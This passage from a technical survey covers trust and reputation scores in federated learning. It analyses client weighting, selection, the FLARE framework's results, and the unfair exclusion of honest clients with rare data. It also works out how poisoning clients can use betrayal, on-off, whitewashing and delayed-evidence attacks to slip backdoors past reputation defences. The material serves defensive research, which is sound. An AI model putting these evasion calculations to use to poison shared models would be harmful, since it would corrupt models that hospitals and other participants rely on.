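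The server could count at most 2,000 examples per client, which would reduce E's weight to 16%. It could also cube the scores, which would reduce it to 7%. But cubing also cuts the weight of D, which may be a newcomer with no bad rounds, from 5% to less than 3%.

Blocking E removes its influence, but C's update then makes up half of the average. If E was honest, the server has also discarded 60% of the round's data.

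Only the ratios between scores matter in this formula. If all five clients had a score of 0.3, they would have the same weights as if they all had 0.9. To make low scores shrink the model's update, the server can divide by $\sum_j n_j$ instead. In the example, this would halve the update, because the clients have 10,000 examples in total and the products of example count and score add up to 5,000.

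### Choosing who takes part

When there are more clients than places in a round, the server can favour those with high scores. In *VARS-FL* (2026), the server ranks clients by

$$R_i = \bar{Q}_i \,\log(1 + p_i)$$

where $\bar{Q}_i$ is the average of a client's five most recent quality grades and $p_i$ is the number of rounds it has taken part in. The logarithm makes each extra round count for less, but participation can still outweigh quality. With natural logarithms, a client with an average grade of 0.6 and 50 rounds gets 2.36, while one with a grade of 0.9 and five rounds gets 1.61. Even a perfect grade would give the second client only 1.79, and the server decides how many rounds it gets.

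The server therefore picks clients uniformly at random in the first rounds and later reserves a share of the places for random picks. With 100 clients, ten places and a 20% random share, eight places go to the highest-ranked clients and two go to clients picked at random from the other 92. Each of these has about a 2% chance per round, so it waits 46 rounds on average to be picked.

*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) takes the opposite approach and discounts clients that took part recently. The server multiplies a client's reputation by $\delta^{c}$, where $c$ is the number of times it picked the client in the last five rounds. If $\delta = 0.8$, a client with a reputation of 0.9 that was picked in all five rounds is ranked at 0.29, below a client with a reputation of 0.4 that wasn't picked in any of them.

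Using the same score to select and weight clients penalises a client twice for a low score. Suppose the server picks clients with probability proportional to their scores and then weights their updates by those scores. A client with a score of 0.3 then has a ninth of the long-run influence of a client with a score of 0.9 and the same amount of data. It would have a third if the server used the scores for only one of the two steps.

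Some methods include selection by score, but their published results do not test it. Cai and colleagues' algorithm selects clients partly by reputation, but in their experiments the server picked 10% of clients at random each round. Younesi and colleagues also picked at random among clients that met the reputation threshold.

### FLARE and soft exclusion

A blocking threshold can give clients with nearly equal scores very different influence. With a threshold of 0.4, a client scoring 0.41 takes part while one scoring 0.39 is blocked, even though the gap could be due to chance. Adaptive Federated Averaging reduces this problem by blocking a client only when there is enough evidence. FLARE, a 2025 framework by Younesi and colleagues, instead gradually reduces a suspect client's weight before excluding it.

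A round begins with clients adding random noise to their updates, a technique called local differential privacy that makes it harder for the server to infer their data. The server then calculates three scores from what it receives:

- **Consistency.** The server takes the cosine between the client's update and a moving average of its earlier updates, and averages the result over time with λ = 0.7.
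- **Anomaly.** The server measures the update's distance $d$ from the round's mean, scaling each parameter by its variance. The score is 1 up to $d = 2.5$ and $\exp(-0.5(d-2.5))$ beyond it.
- **Temporal behaviour.** The client's recent participation rate counts for 70% and the steadiness of its response times for 30%.

The printed anomaly formula cannot work for a large model. Its distance sums differences over all parameters, so with the CIFAR-10 model's 11.2 million parameters, even an ordinary honest update would be about 3,300 units from the mean and score practically zero. The implementation presumably divides by the number of parameters.

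The server combines the three scores into a reputation $R$. It gives more weight to scores that vary between clients and that separate previously suspected clients from the rest. It also favours the anomaly score early in training and the consistency score later. These adjustments probably change the weights only slightly. If the server multiplies variance by separation, as the description suggests, a score with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a separation of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.36 even after the late-training and label-flipping boosts, compared with 0.33 under equal weighting.

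The reputation threshold is

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{anomaly rate}$$

The threshold Θ rises as training converges and falls when the server finds more suspicious clients. A client whose trust score $R$ is at or above Θ keeps its full weight, one between Θ/2 and Θ gets a weight of $R/\Theta$, and one below Θ/2 is excluded. If convergence is 0.5 and no clients look suspicious, Θ is 0.7 and the server excludes clients below 0.35. If 40% of clients look suspicious, Θ falls to 0.5 and the cut-off to 0.25. Client E, with a score of 0.3, is therefore excluded when no clients look suspicious but readmitted during an attack. Younesi and colleagues lower the threshold to avoid removing too many clients, but this also helps attackers.

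Soft exclusion can be weaker than ordinary score weighting. With Θ = 0.5, clients A to D keep their full weight and E's weight is multiplied by 0.6, so E makes up 47% of the average, compared with 36% in the table. The paper's pseudocode instead uses $R$ as the factor for every client above Θ/2, which would give 36% again. In both versions, the server shortens unusually long updates to the round's median length, which limits how far E can move the model.

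### FLARE's results

Younesi and colleagues ran FLARE with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. They made 5% to 30% of the clients hostile and used three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 20% hostile clients, the final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
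| Random noise as updates | 90.6 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9 | 89.4 | 85.5 |
| Harmful in 30% of rounds | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| ALIE | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |

In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), colluding clients estimate the spread of honest updates and keep their harmful updates within that spread. Statistical Mimicry, which Younesi and colleagues designed themselves, mixes an honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small push in the same direction every round. FLARE handles the four cruder attacks well, but the paper's claim of high accuracy under ALIE holds only for MNIST.

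The paper also reports F1 scores for detecting malicious clients, but some of these seem to measure something else, possibly how well the model classifies images. The F1 score is 0.958 on MNIST with no attack, when there were no malicious clients to detect. Under ALIE, the F1 scores are 0.863, 0.293 and 0.226, identical to the model's accuracies in the table above.

Soft exclusion contributed more than any other component. On CIFAR-10 with random-noise attackers, removing it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 83.5% when 5% of clients were hostile, and from 85.1% to 76.7% when 30% were. The drop was about the same in both cases, so soft exclusion may have helped mainly by retaining honest clients' useful updates.

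It is harder to judge how well FLARE scores noisy updates. Each client limits its update to length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $C\sigma$ to every parameter. With 11.2 million parameters, the noise is about 3,300σ times as long as a full-length update. Even at σ = 0.001, two identical full-length updates would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 after the noise is added. The paper's list of settings gives no value for σ. With 5% hostile clients, removing the noise reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 90.4%, although noise normally makes a model worse. Younesi and colleagues conclude that privacy and robustness are compatible here, but without σ the result is little evidence of whether this holds under stronger privacy.

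*FLARE: Defending Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Latent Space Representations* (2022) describes an unrelated defence with the same name. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), the server runs an auxiliary dataset through each client's model and calculates trust scores from the values in the second-to-last layer.

### When exclusion stops the evidence

If the server never picks a client, it learns nothing new about that client. Suppose clients start with a Beta(1, 1) prior, old evidence doesn't decay, and the server stops picking a client as soon as its score falls below 0.5. This happens when the client's bad rounds first outnumber its good ones. For a client that passes each round with probability θ above one half, the chance that this ever happens is

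$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

An ordinary honest client that passes in 90% of rounds has an 11% chance of being permanently excluded. For the honest hospital that the detector flags in 40% of rounds, the chance is 67%. If the server kept testing the hospital, the hospital's score would have only about a 6% chance of being below 0.5 after fifty rounds, so more evidence would have corrected most of these mistaken exclusions.

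If evidence decays every round, an excluded client eventually gets back in, because its score drifts towards the prior. FLARE's pseudocode instead moves scores away from a cut-off of Θ/2. After each round, every client's reputation, even if the server did not pick that client, rises by 0.05 if it is at or above the cut-off and falls by 0.15 otherwise. A client that starts at 0.5 and stays above the cut-off would reach 1 after ten idle rounds, while one that starts at 0.2 and stays below it would reach 0 after two.

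Some scores also penalise clients directly for not being picked. When FLARE picks ten of 100 clients at random, the average participation rate is 0.1, so even a perfectly reliable client has an average temporal score of at most 0.37. If selection depends on reputation, a client that the server picks less often loses reputation, so the server then picks it even less.

Cai and colleagues include the same kind of measure. Their grade gives 50% of the weight to agreement with the other updates, 30% to participation and 20% to the stability of update lengths, and the stability term can be at most zero. With 10% of clients taking part in each round, an honest client's average grade could be at most 0.53, but the paper reports honest reputations above 0.85. The experiments must have used a different measure of participation, perhaps the share of invitations that a client accepted, which would also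 be fairer.

### Honest clients with rare data

Scores can also influence the standard by which the server judges updates, as they do in Adaptive Federated Averaging.

Suppose ten honest clients have equal amounts of data. Eight have common data and send the update (1, 0), and two have rare data and send (0, 1). The average is (0.8, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the common update and 0.24 with the rare one. If the server weights the next average by these similarities, the rare clients' combined share falls from 20% to 5.9%. If it then recalculates the weights using the new average, their share falls to 1.5%, and each further round divides their weight relative to the other clients by four. A score with memory would slow this decline but not stop it.

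The same process would remove two hostile clients just as effectively, so the problem would not show up in a test where all the outliers are hostile. Comparing updates with an unweighted sum, as Cai and colleagues do, would stop the decline at 5.9% in this example. A trusted reference dataset that includes rare cases would help more.

The example keeps the updates fixed, but in real training they would change with the model. As the rare clients lose influence, the model fits their data worse, so their local training is likely to produce larger updates in a direction that the server already treats as suspicious.

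Some defences against collusion add to this risk. Cai and colleagues group similar updates and jointly penalise groups that deviate from the general trend. They report that this caught 85% of colluding groups with fewer than 5% false positives. But three children's hospitals in a network of general hospitals could also form such a group, because they treat similar patients, who differ from those at the other hospitals.

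Cai and colleagues measure fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same reputation or reward. Their method scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 when 40% of clients were strategic, compared with 0.48 for plain averaging. A low value shows that rewards are roughly equal, but equal rewards can be unfair to honest clients. If every client got the same reward, the coefficient would be zero, even though clients that skipped most of the training would get as much as those that did all of it. The coefficient also does not show whether the model works for the children's hospitals.

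### Keeping a way back

The simplest remedy is a minimum selection probability. For each place in a round, the server can pick client $k$ with probability

$$\pi_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and ε is the share of picks that ignore the scores. With 20 hospitals, five places and ε = 0.2, even a hospital with a score of zero would take part about once every 20 rounds, which would give the server about ten observations over a 200-round run. The cost is that hostile clients also take part occasionally.

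To reduce that harm, the server can put a client on probation instead of banning it permanently. It asks the client to keep training and tests its updates without adding them to the model. Because the client spends computing time without influencing the model, probation should have a fixed length and a clear condition for readmission.

New clients also need an initial trust score. Cai and colleagues compared giving every new client the same score with setting the score from its first five rounds. When new clients made up 20% of the network from round 100, accuracy fell by 9.7% with the fixed score and by 3.5% with the early assessment. Honest new clients given the fixed score had less than half of the normal weight at first and took more than 40 rounds to catch up, compared with 20 rounds for those assessed early. These figures are hard to reconcile with picking 10% of clients at random each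 round, since a client would then take part in only about two of 20 rounds.

Keeping separate scores for different tasks helps clients whose data suits some models better than others. A hospital with unusual heart patients may have ordinary X-rays, so flags on the heart model should not reduce its weight in the X-ray model. But each score then has less evidence behind it. If the server divides 50 rounds equally between five tasks, it has ten observations per task. It can use the hospital's record on other tasks as a weak prior, equivalent to perhaps two rounds of evidence, so that evidence from the new task soon outweighs it.

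A person should also review exclusions, particularly when the clients are a few known institutions. In Cai and colleagues' design, a sudden drop in score after a long stable period triggers manual inspection. That trigger would not help a hospital whose score was low from the start, so any long exclusion should also trigger a review. The reviewer could train one version of the model with the hospital's updates and one without, then compare them on data from similar patients. If the hospital's updates improve the model for those patients, the detector is probably penalising the hospital for having unusual data.

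### When scores affect pay

Scores can also determine which clients are selected and how much they earn. Kang and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019, using reputation to choose mobile devices and contract theory to design their pay. The party that needs the model offers several combinations of work and pay, and each device picks the one it prefers. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that such schemes cannot work with phones that join only once.

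Kang and colleagues calculated reputation with a version of subjective logic that several later systems adopted. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024) calls it a popular choice for systems that keep reputations on a blockchain. *A Survey on Participant Selection for Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2022) explains that the method combines a task publisher's own experience of a client with recommendations from other publishers. Publishers can therefore use a client's history from other tasks when it is new to theirs, but a mistaken score from one publisher can make an honest client lose work with others.

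Cai and colleagues set a client's reward for a round at

$$\text{reward} = \eta\, r\, \alpha$$

where η is the pay rate, $r$ is the client's reputation and α is the cosine between its update and the sum of all updates. With η = 1, a typical client with $r = 0.9$ and α = 0.9 earns 0.81. An honest hospital with rare data might have $r = 0.6$ and α = 0.5 and earn 0.30. If the round costs each of them 0.40 in computing and staff time, the first makes a profit of 0.41 and the second loses 0.10. The hospital pays twice for the same difference, because α also feeds into its reputation.

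Honest training is provably the better choice if the pay rate η exceeds the cost saved by cheating divided by the product of α and the reputation that cheating would lose. All else being equal, the hospital would need a pay rate 1.8 times the typical client's for honest work to be worthwhile. It may instead leave, and the model would then lose its only data on those patients.

*Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) describes a reverse auction for recruiting clients. Each client bids the payment it wants, and the server favors low bids from clients with good reputations. A minimum reputation score would shut out newcomers, who cannot build a reputation until they are hired.

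Tan addresses this by changing the hiring rule during training. While the model improves on schedule, the server hires the lowest bidders whatever their scores. When progress falls behind, the server spends more and hires only clients with a score of at least 0.7. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and, without decay, reaches 0.75 after two good rounds, so it can qualify after a short period of cheap work. Tan reports costs 33.65% lower on average than those of the best competing method, but calculates this as a percentage of the new method's own cost. Relative to the competitor's cost, the saving was 10% on MNIST, 25% on FashionMNIST and 36% on a harder set of handwritten characters, or about 24% on average.

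An honest client with a wrongly low score can recover in this auction only by bidding the lowest. If its updates pass just 60% of the time because its data is unusual, its score will settle near 0.6, and it will usually miss the better-paid rounds however long it takes part. A hostile client that values access more than money can also underbid any honest client, and Tan's experiments did not include such a bidder.

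## Attackers who behave well before they attack

A trust score predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones, so it fails when a client behaves well only to gain trust. When such a client attacks, its good record gives it a large weight in the average, and a server that selects clients by score will keep picking it.

### Betrayal, on-off and whitewashing attacks

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, studied systems in which members of a network rate one another. Three patterns from that literature carry over to federated learning:

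- **Betrayal attack.** A client behaves well until its score is high and then sends harmful updates. The old evidence keeps the score up for a while. Hoffman and colleagues call such participants traitors.
- **On-off attack.** A client mixes good and bad rounds so that its score stays above the server's threshold. It never needs a perfect record, only a sufficient one.
- **Whitewashing.** A client lets its score collapse and then escapes the bad record, usually by rejoining under a new identity with a newcomer's score.

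The survey also describes the oscillation attack, a team version of the on-off pattern. Some members of the team misbehave while the others rebuild their reputations, and then they swap roles.

Hoffman and colleagues trace these attacks to the scoring formula. If a formula treats old and recent actions alike, a long history of good behaviour outweighs current misbehaviour, and a short attack carries little risk. If it counts only bad events, a newcomer has the same score as a participant with years of good behaviour, so an attacker loses nothing by switching to a new identity. CORE, one system in their survey, gives older observations more weight than recent ones so that a brief fault has little effect on a mobile device's reputation, but the same rule would protect a participant who behaves well and then attacks.

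### How long a good record protects an attacker

The update rule shows how many bad rounds a good record allows. The counts below follow from the formulas and do not come from published experiments. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 1), the detector makes no mistakes, and the server drops a client when its score falls below 0.5. A client passes 200 rounds and then attacks in every round. Without decay, its score after $F$ bad rounds is

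$$r = \frac{201}{202+F}$$

The trust score equals 0.5 after 200 bad rounds and falls below 0.5 at the 201st. Each extra good round before the attack allows the attacker one more bad round before the score falls below 0.5.

When counts decay, a client with a long good record starts its attack with a good count of $m = 1/(1-\lambda)$ and a bad count of zero. After $k$ bad rounds, the counts are $m\lambda^k$ and $m(1-\lambda^k)$. The score falls below 0.5 once $\lambda^k$ is less than one half. This takes one half-life of an observation, rounded up to a whole round, which is 7 rounds for $\lambda = 0.9$, 14 for $\lambda = 0.95$ and 69 for $\lambda = 0.99$.

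Good rounds beyond a certain number do not earn an attacker more bad ones. An attacker needs 21 good rounds to reach the maximum of 7 bad rounds, 58 to reach the maximum of 14, and 393 to reach the maximum of 69. With λ = 0.99, an attacker with only 200 good rounds gets 63 bad rounds instead of 69.

Weighting the average by the score reduces the effect of such a burst only slightly, because the score falls gradually. With λ = 0.95, the attacker's scores over its 14 bad rounds add up to about 10, so weighting removes less than a third of its total influence.

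If the detector made no mistakes, the server could discard each bad update on arrival and would not need the score to stop the attack. The burst length matters when test results arrive after the server has combined the updates, or when the detector misses some bad ones. Suppose it catches 70% of bad updates and never flags good ones. After $k$ bad rounds, the average share of good outcomes in the record is $0.3 + 0.7\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this falls below one half after 25 rounds instead of 14. The detector would miss seven or eight of those 25 updates, which would reach the model even if the server discarded every flagged update. Without decay, a client with 200 good rounds could attack for about 500 rounds before its share fell below one half.

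Adaptive Federated Averaging is even slower, because it requires 95% confidence that a client passes at most half the time before blocking it. A client with 200 good rounds can fail about 235 times before the server blocks it, compared with six times for a client with no record. In a run of 100 rounds, a client could behave well for 50 and attack in the other 50 without being blocked, because blocking it would take 69 bad rounds.

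The method also rejects flagged updates in each round, so this delay does harm only when the similarity test misses bad updates. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler or less aggressive attacks might get past their method, and they did not test it against clients that behave well before they attack.

### How often an on-off attacker can misbehave

Now suppose the server requires a score of at least τ, and a client attacks in a fraction $q$ of rounds for as long as training lasts. With a perfect detector and a Beta(1, 1) prior, its long-run average score is

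$$\bar r = \frac{1 + m(1-q)}{m+2}$$

Setting this equal to τ gives the largest share of bad rounds that the client can sustain:

$$q_{\max} = (1-\tau) - (2\tau-1)(1-\lambda)$$

For a threshold of 0.8, the first term is 20% and the second reduces it by at most a few percentage points. The next table, also calculated from the update rule, compares this rate with the length of a burst. The last column shows how many good rounds a client with a completely bad record needs to return to a score of 0.8.

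| λ | Bad rounds before the score falls below 0.5 | Sustainable share of bad rounds, threshold 0.8 | Good rounds to recover to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 14% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 17% | 35 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 19% | 164 |
| No decay, after 200 rounds | 201 | 20% in the long run | 803 |

Faster decay shortens an attacker's burst but has little effect on its long-run attack rate, which the threshold limits. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the burst by 90% but reduces the sustainable rate only from 19% to 14%. With λ = 0.9, a client that attacks in 14% of rounds sends 28 bad updates over 200 rounds, four times as many as one that attacks in a single burst.

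Raising the threshold reduces the rate more effectively. With λ = 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 lets an attacker send bad updates in only 6% of rounds. But an honest client that the detector flags in 10% of rounds has an average score of 0.86, so the server would exclude it most of the time. The detector's false positives therefore limit how strict the threshold can be. When the detector misses attacks, attackers can send bad updates more often. If it catches 70% of bad updates and flags no good ones, a threshold of 0.8 allows them in 24% of rounds instead of 17%.

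These rates keep the average score at the threshold, so the actual score sometimes falls below it. If the server excludes a client the first time this happens, a client that spaces its attacks evenly can attack in one round out of 12 with λ = 0.9, one in 7 with λ = 0.95 and one in 6 with λ = 0.99. Colluding clients can get around this limit by taking turns. With λ = 0.95, seven of them could deliver one bad update every round without any of their scores falling below 0.8.

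Fast forgetting also makes it easy for a client to regain trust after an attack. With λ = 0.9, even a client that has failed every round for so long that its earlier record no longer counts needs only 19 good rounds to return to a score of 0.8. This helps a hospital that has repaired faulty software, but it also lets a hostile client regain trust and attack again. Either client can recover this way only if the server keeps testing it.

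### When a single late attack is enough

These counts limit the number of bad updates but not the damage they do. One unrestricted update can move a plain average anywhere, so an attacker limited to a burst of seven rounds may need only one.

The same malicious update also does more lasting harm late in training, because fewer honest rounds follow to correct it. Suppose each honest round removes 10% of the error an attack has added. An attack that ends 50 rounds before training stops leaves about 0.5% of its initial error, while an attack in the last round leaves all of it. Real models do not recover at a fixed rate, and some backdoors may fade slowly.

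The server may lower the attacker's score as soon as it sees the harmful update, but if training has ended, this is too late to protect the model. A client that plans to leave after the run also has no reason to protect its score in the final rounds. An institution that expects to join later projects has more to lose if its record follows it.

A server can make the last round harder to predict by stopping training at a random point, but a client with a high score could still happen to attack shortly before the end.

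### Attacks that leave no bad evidence

The calculations so far assume that a bad update produces a bad outcome at least some of the time. If harmful updates pass the detector exactly as often as honest ones, they produce the same counts on average, and the attacker's score is as high as an honest client's. Changing λ, the prior or the threshold cannot help, because the record contains nothing that distinguishes the attacker from the honest client.

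A detector that catches only a few attacks has nearly the same problem. If it catches a fraction $p$ of bad updates, a client that attacks in every round still passes a fraction $1-p$ of the time. The client's average score never falls below 0.5 unless $p$ is above 0.5, whatever the decay factor. For example, if the detector catches 18% of bad updates, the attacker passes 82% of the time, and with a Beta(1, 1) prior and λ = 0.95, its average score would be 0.79.

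Researchers have demonstrated attacks that combine ordinary-looking updates over many rounds. A good record can make such an attack more effective. An attacker that stays close to the other clients' updates could keep a score of 0.95, while the honest hospital that the detector flags in 40% of rounds would average 0.59 with the same prior and decay. A server that weights by score would give the attacker about 60% more influence than the hospital for the same amount of data.

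### Why self-interested clients spend a good score

The calculations show what an attacker can do with a good score. Economists and computer scientists have also studied when a participant would want to do it. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, modelled a rational participant that knows the scoring rule and chooses the actions that earn it the most. They then judged each reputation system by four measures:

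- **Monotonicity.** Participants that make better long-term partners should end with better scores.
- **Accuracy.** The score should move close to its final value in one step, whatever the starting belief.
- **Convergence.** Small errors near the final value should shrink quickly.
- **Unambiguity.** Each kind of participant should have exactly one final score.

In their test, a participant decides whether to do a favour that leaves it worse off, then receives a reward that depends on its score. When the reward rose in proportion to a Beta score, nobody did any favours. Even participants with good scores just collected their rewards, so all scores moved towards the minimum. The final score therefore no longer distinguished patient participants from greedy ones.

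A small calculation with their formulas shows why. Suppose a participant has five good and five bad outcomes, doing a favour lowers its payoff by 10, and a perfect score would earn a reward of 20 per round. Doing the favour leaves the score 0.083 higher than refusing, which adds 1.67 to the next reward. If the participant values each later reward 20% less than the one before, all the future gains together are worth at most 8.3, which is less than the 10 lost by doing the favour.

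The Beta score did better when rewards rose steeply at low scores and flattened at high ones. A model that estimates each participant's patience directly performed best, with an error of 0.014 to 0.028, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the Beta score. Hazard had proposed a version of that model, and Hazard and Singh note that it was designed for this kind of problem.

Weighting updates by trust score resembles the proportional case, because a client's influence rises roughly in proportion to its score. The results therefore apply best to a client that wants influence or pay and saves money by skipping training, and less well to a saboteur. Hazard and Singh did not test individual participants with discount factors above 0.9, and at 0.9 a reward 20 rounds away is worth 12% of an immediate one. A saboteur may be willing to wait 200 rounds, and it values damage to the model rather than a stream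 of rewards. Hazard and Singh suggest studying malicious participants as a variation on their method.

### Why reputations wear out in long relationships

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied an infinitely repeated game in which one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and see only noisy public signals of its past actions. The opponents do not know whether the player is committed to a fixed action or acts in its own interest. The paper proves that if the fixed action and the opponents' best response to it are not an equilibrium of a single round, a self-interested player cannot imitate the committed one forever, and the opponents will almost surely learn its type.

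A bad action does less harm to a player's reputation as the player's record grows. Cripps and colleagues explain that opponents' beliefs eventually settle, so one more signal barely changes them and one small deviation does the player almost no harm. Many such deviations eventually reveal the player's type. If opponents could observe every action perfectly, the first deviation could expose the player, and the threat of exposure could sustain a reputation permanently.

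With undecayed Beta counts, a bad round lowers a client's score less the longer the client has behaved well. After ten good rounds, a bad one lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.846, but after 200 good rounds, it lowers the score by only 0.005. Hazard and Singh warn that scores based on lifetime counts become harder to change with age. With λ = 0.95, the first bad round after a long good record lowers the score by about 0.045, however long that record is.

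Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs a way to keep renewing uncertainty about a player's type, such as letting the type change over time. Decay does something similar by moving the server's estimate partway back to the prior every round.

A training run meets some of the theorem's assumptions. Detectors are noisy, and any kind of update can usually lead to a good or bad outcome. But the theorem also requires signals that eventually distinguish one action from another, and that requirement isn't met if attacks pass the detector as often as honest updates do. The theorem also describes only what happens eventually, and a run of a few hundred rounds may end before the server learns anything.

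The theorem also assumes that each opponent responds as best it can, but a server usually applies a fixed rule. The player in the theorem can work out its own reputation, while a client may never see its score. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up by the same economists, studies reputations that the player cannot observe, which is closer to the case of a server that keeps its scores secret.

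### Planning around a short memory

Forgetting also gives attackers opportunities. *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz) studies a long-lived player whose short-lived opponents see only its last $K$ actions, and finds that limited records greatly change equilibrium behaviour. A player can rebuild trust after misbehaving because the offence eventually drops out of the record its opponents see.

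A fixed window makes it especially easy for a client to offset bad updates with good ones. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a window of 20 rounds and a threshold of 0.8, a client can send three bad updates followed by 17 good ones and repeat the pattern indefinitely. Once the window is full, its score stays at about 0.82. Exponential decay reduces the weight of a bad update gradually instead of dropping it at a set round, but a client that knows λ can still calculate when its score will recover.

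The model only partly matches a server. New opponents in the model cannot see older records, whereas a server can store every record and still give older ones less weight. It can therefore use recent records to weight updates and keep the complete history for an investigation. The model's opponents also respond strategically, so its equilibria do not directly predict what happens under a fixed scoring rule.

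### Attacking before the evidence arrives

An attacker can also exploit the delay before bad evidence reaches those who rely on the score. Sirur and Muller (2019), in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, modelled users who exchange reports about an attacker at random times. At each opportunity, the attacker can treat one user well, treat one badly or wait. Users judge the attacker only by how many good and bad actions they have heard about.

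Sirur and Muller proved that if old reports never lose weight, the attacker's best order is to cooperate first, wait for the good reports to spread, and then misbehave as much as possible before users reject it. This order works because the score depends only on counts, so moving a good action earlier never makes the final record worse, and it gives users more time to hear about that action before the first bad one.

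They also found that more communication between users hurts the attacker on average. Deciding whether an attacker can complete a given number of bad actions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty is weak protection for a training run, because an attacker can do considerable damage without finding the best plan.

Sirur and Muller deliberately make their model pessimistic by assuming that the attacker knows the whole sequence of communications in advance. This form of the attack is impossible when a single server tests every update immediately, because no users have to wait for news. Delays occur when several organisations share reputations, when a network has no central server, or when a test takes several rounds. If results arrive five rounds late and λ = 0.95, the client from the earlier example gets 19 bad rounds instead of 14,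 and it keeps its full score for the first five. Sirur and Muller say that nobody knows how common such attacks are, because there are no well-reported cases.

### Leaving and rejoining under a new name

In whitewashing, an attacker abandons an identity with a bad record and rejoins under a new one, so it doesn't matter how long the server remembers the old record. If newcomers start with a trust score of 0.5 and the server drops clients only below 0.5, each new identity can attack immediately with about half of a trusted client's weight. After one bad round its score falls to about 0.33, and the attacker discards it.

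A stricter threshold forces each identity to behave well first. With a threshold of 0.8, λ = 0.95 and a Beta(1, 1) prior, a newcomer needs four good rounds to reach it. An attacker with unlimited identities could send one bad update every five rounds, compared with one every seven if it kept a single identity and never let its score fall below 0.8.

With a heavier prior, an attacker must behave well for longer. With Beta(10, 10) and λ = 0.99, a newcomer needs 36 good rounds, so the attacker manages only one bad update in 37. But with the same prior and faster decay (λ = 0.95), the highest possible score is 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 would exclude every client permanently.

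Honest newcomers have to wait just as long. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They proved that when changing identity is easy, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established a reputation. Their proof assumes a large population of players with limited lifetimes who meet at random and occasionally make mistakes.

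Federated learning partly fits these assumptions. Clients come and go, and detectors sometimes flag honest updates, which has the same effect as a mistake. But clients deal with one server instead of meeting one another at random, and the server can decide who registers. The result is most relevant to open networks, where anyone can create an account or a cryptographic key. A group of twenty hospitals with signed contracts faces little risk from unlimited new identities, but it must still decide how much to trust a new member.

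*Hybrid Jamming Mitigation*, a discussion of a payment network, proposes that gaining a reputation should cost about as much as the damage someone could do by abusing it. This standard is easier to apply to payments, where both amounts are in money. In federated learning, thirty-six rounds of honest training take an attacker some computing time, while a backdoor in a medical model could do far more damage than that time is worth.

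Clients can also escape a bad record by disconnecting and returning under the same name. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, a machine keeps its score only if it returns within 100 cycles. If the system treats later arrivals as newcomers, a machine can erase a bad record by staying away longer, but an honest machine also loses its good record after a long network failure. If the server identifies clients by their connection instead of a lasting account, even a brief interruption erases their record.

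## Limiting the damage when a trusted client turns

A server cannot rule out a betrayal attack, but it can limit how far any client moves the model, regardless of the client's record, and it can make the trust score react faster. The limit is more reliable because it still holds when the score is wrong.

### Capping any client's weight

Suppose seven hospitals have equal trust scores. One has 4,000 examples and the other six have 1,000 each, so the large hospital has 40% of the weight. The server can impose a cap $c$:

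$$\omega_k = \min\left(c,\ \kappa\,\frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}\right)$$

The server chooses κ so that the weights add up to 1. With a cap of 20%, the large hospital gets 20% and each of the others rises from 10% to 13.3%. If the server also shortens any update longer than $C$ to length $C$, the large hospital can move the model by at most $0.2C$ in a round instead of $0.4C$, however good its record. Without the length limit, the hospital could offset the cap by sending an update twice as long.

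The cap also harms honest clients. If all seven hospitals draw from the same distribution, the capped average is as noisy as an ordinary average of 8,571 examples, so the cap wastes about 14% of the data. If the large hospital treats different patients from the rest, the loss is worse, because those patients' share of the average falls by half. The small hospitals also gain weight, so if one of them turns malicious, it can do a third more damage than it could without the cap.

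With seven clients, the lowest possible cap on a client's weight is 1/7, which makes all the weights equal. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also gets equal weights under one choice of settings, where the server removes a fixed number $b$ of the $n$ clients and gives each remaining client a weight of $1/(n-b)$.

Some robust rules also need large clients to be trustworthy. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) requires hostile clients to be a small share of all clients and to hold a small share of the examples. If the large hospital turned hostile, it would be only one client in seven but would hold 40% of the examples. The method also holds large clients to a stricter standard, because an honest update based on four times as much data should have half the random error. This is a sensible check on the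 clients that could do the most harm, but it assumes that they differ from the rest only by chance.

### Robust aggregation in every round

A server that trusts its clients may be tempted to stop using robust aggregation, but a betrayal attack is exactly the case in which it needs a limit that ignores the past. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, combines well with trust scores. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate $v$ and shortens each client's difference from it to at most a radius $R$:

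$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \sum_i \omega_i\,(\Delta_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{R}{\|\Delta_i - v\|}\right)$$

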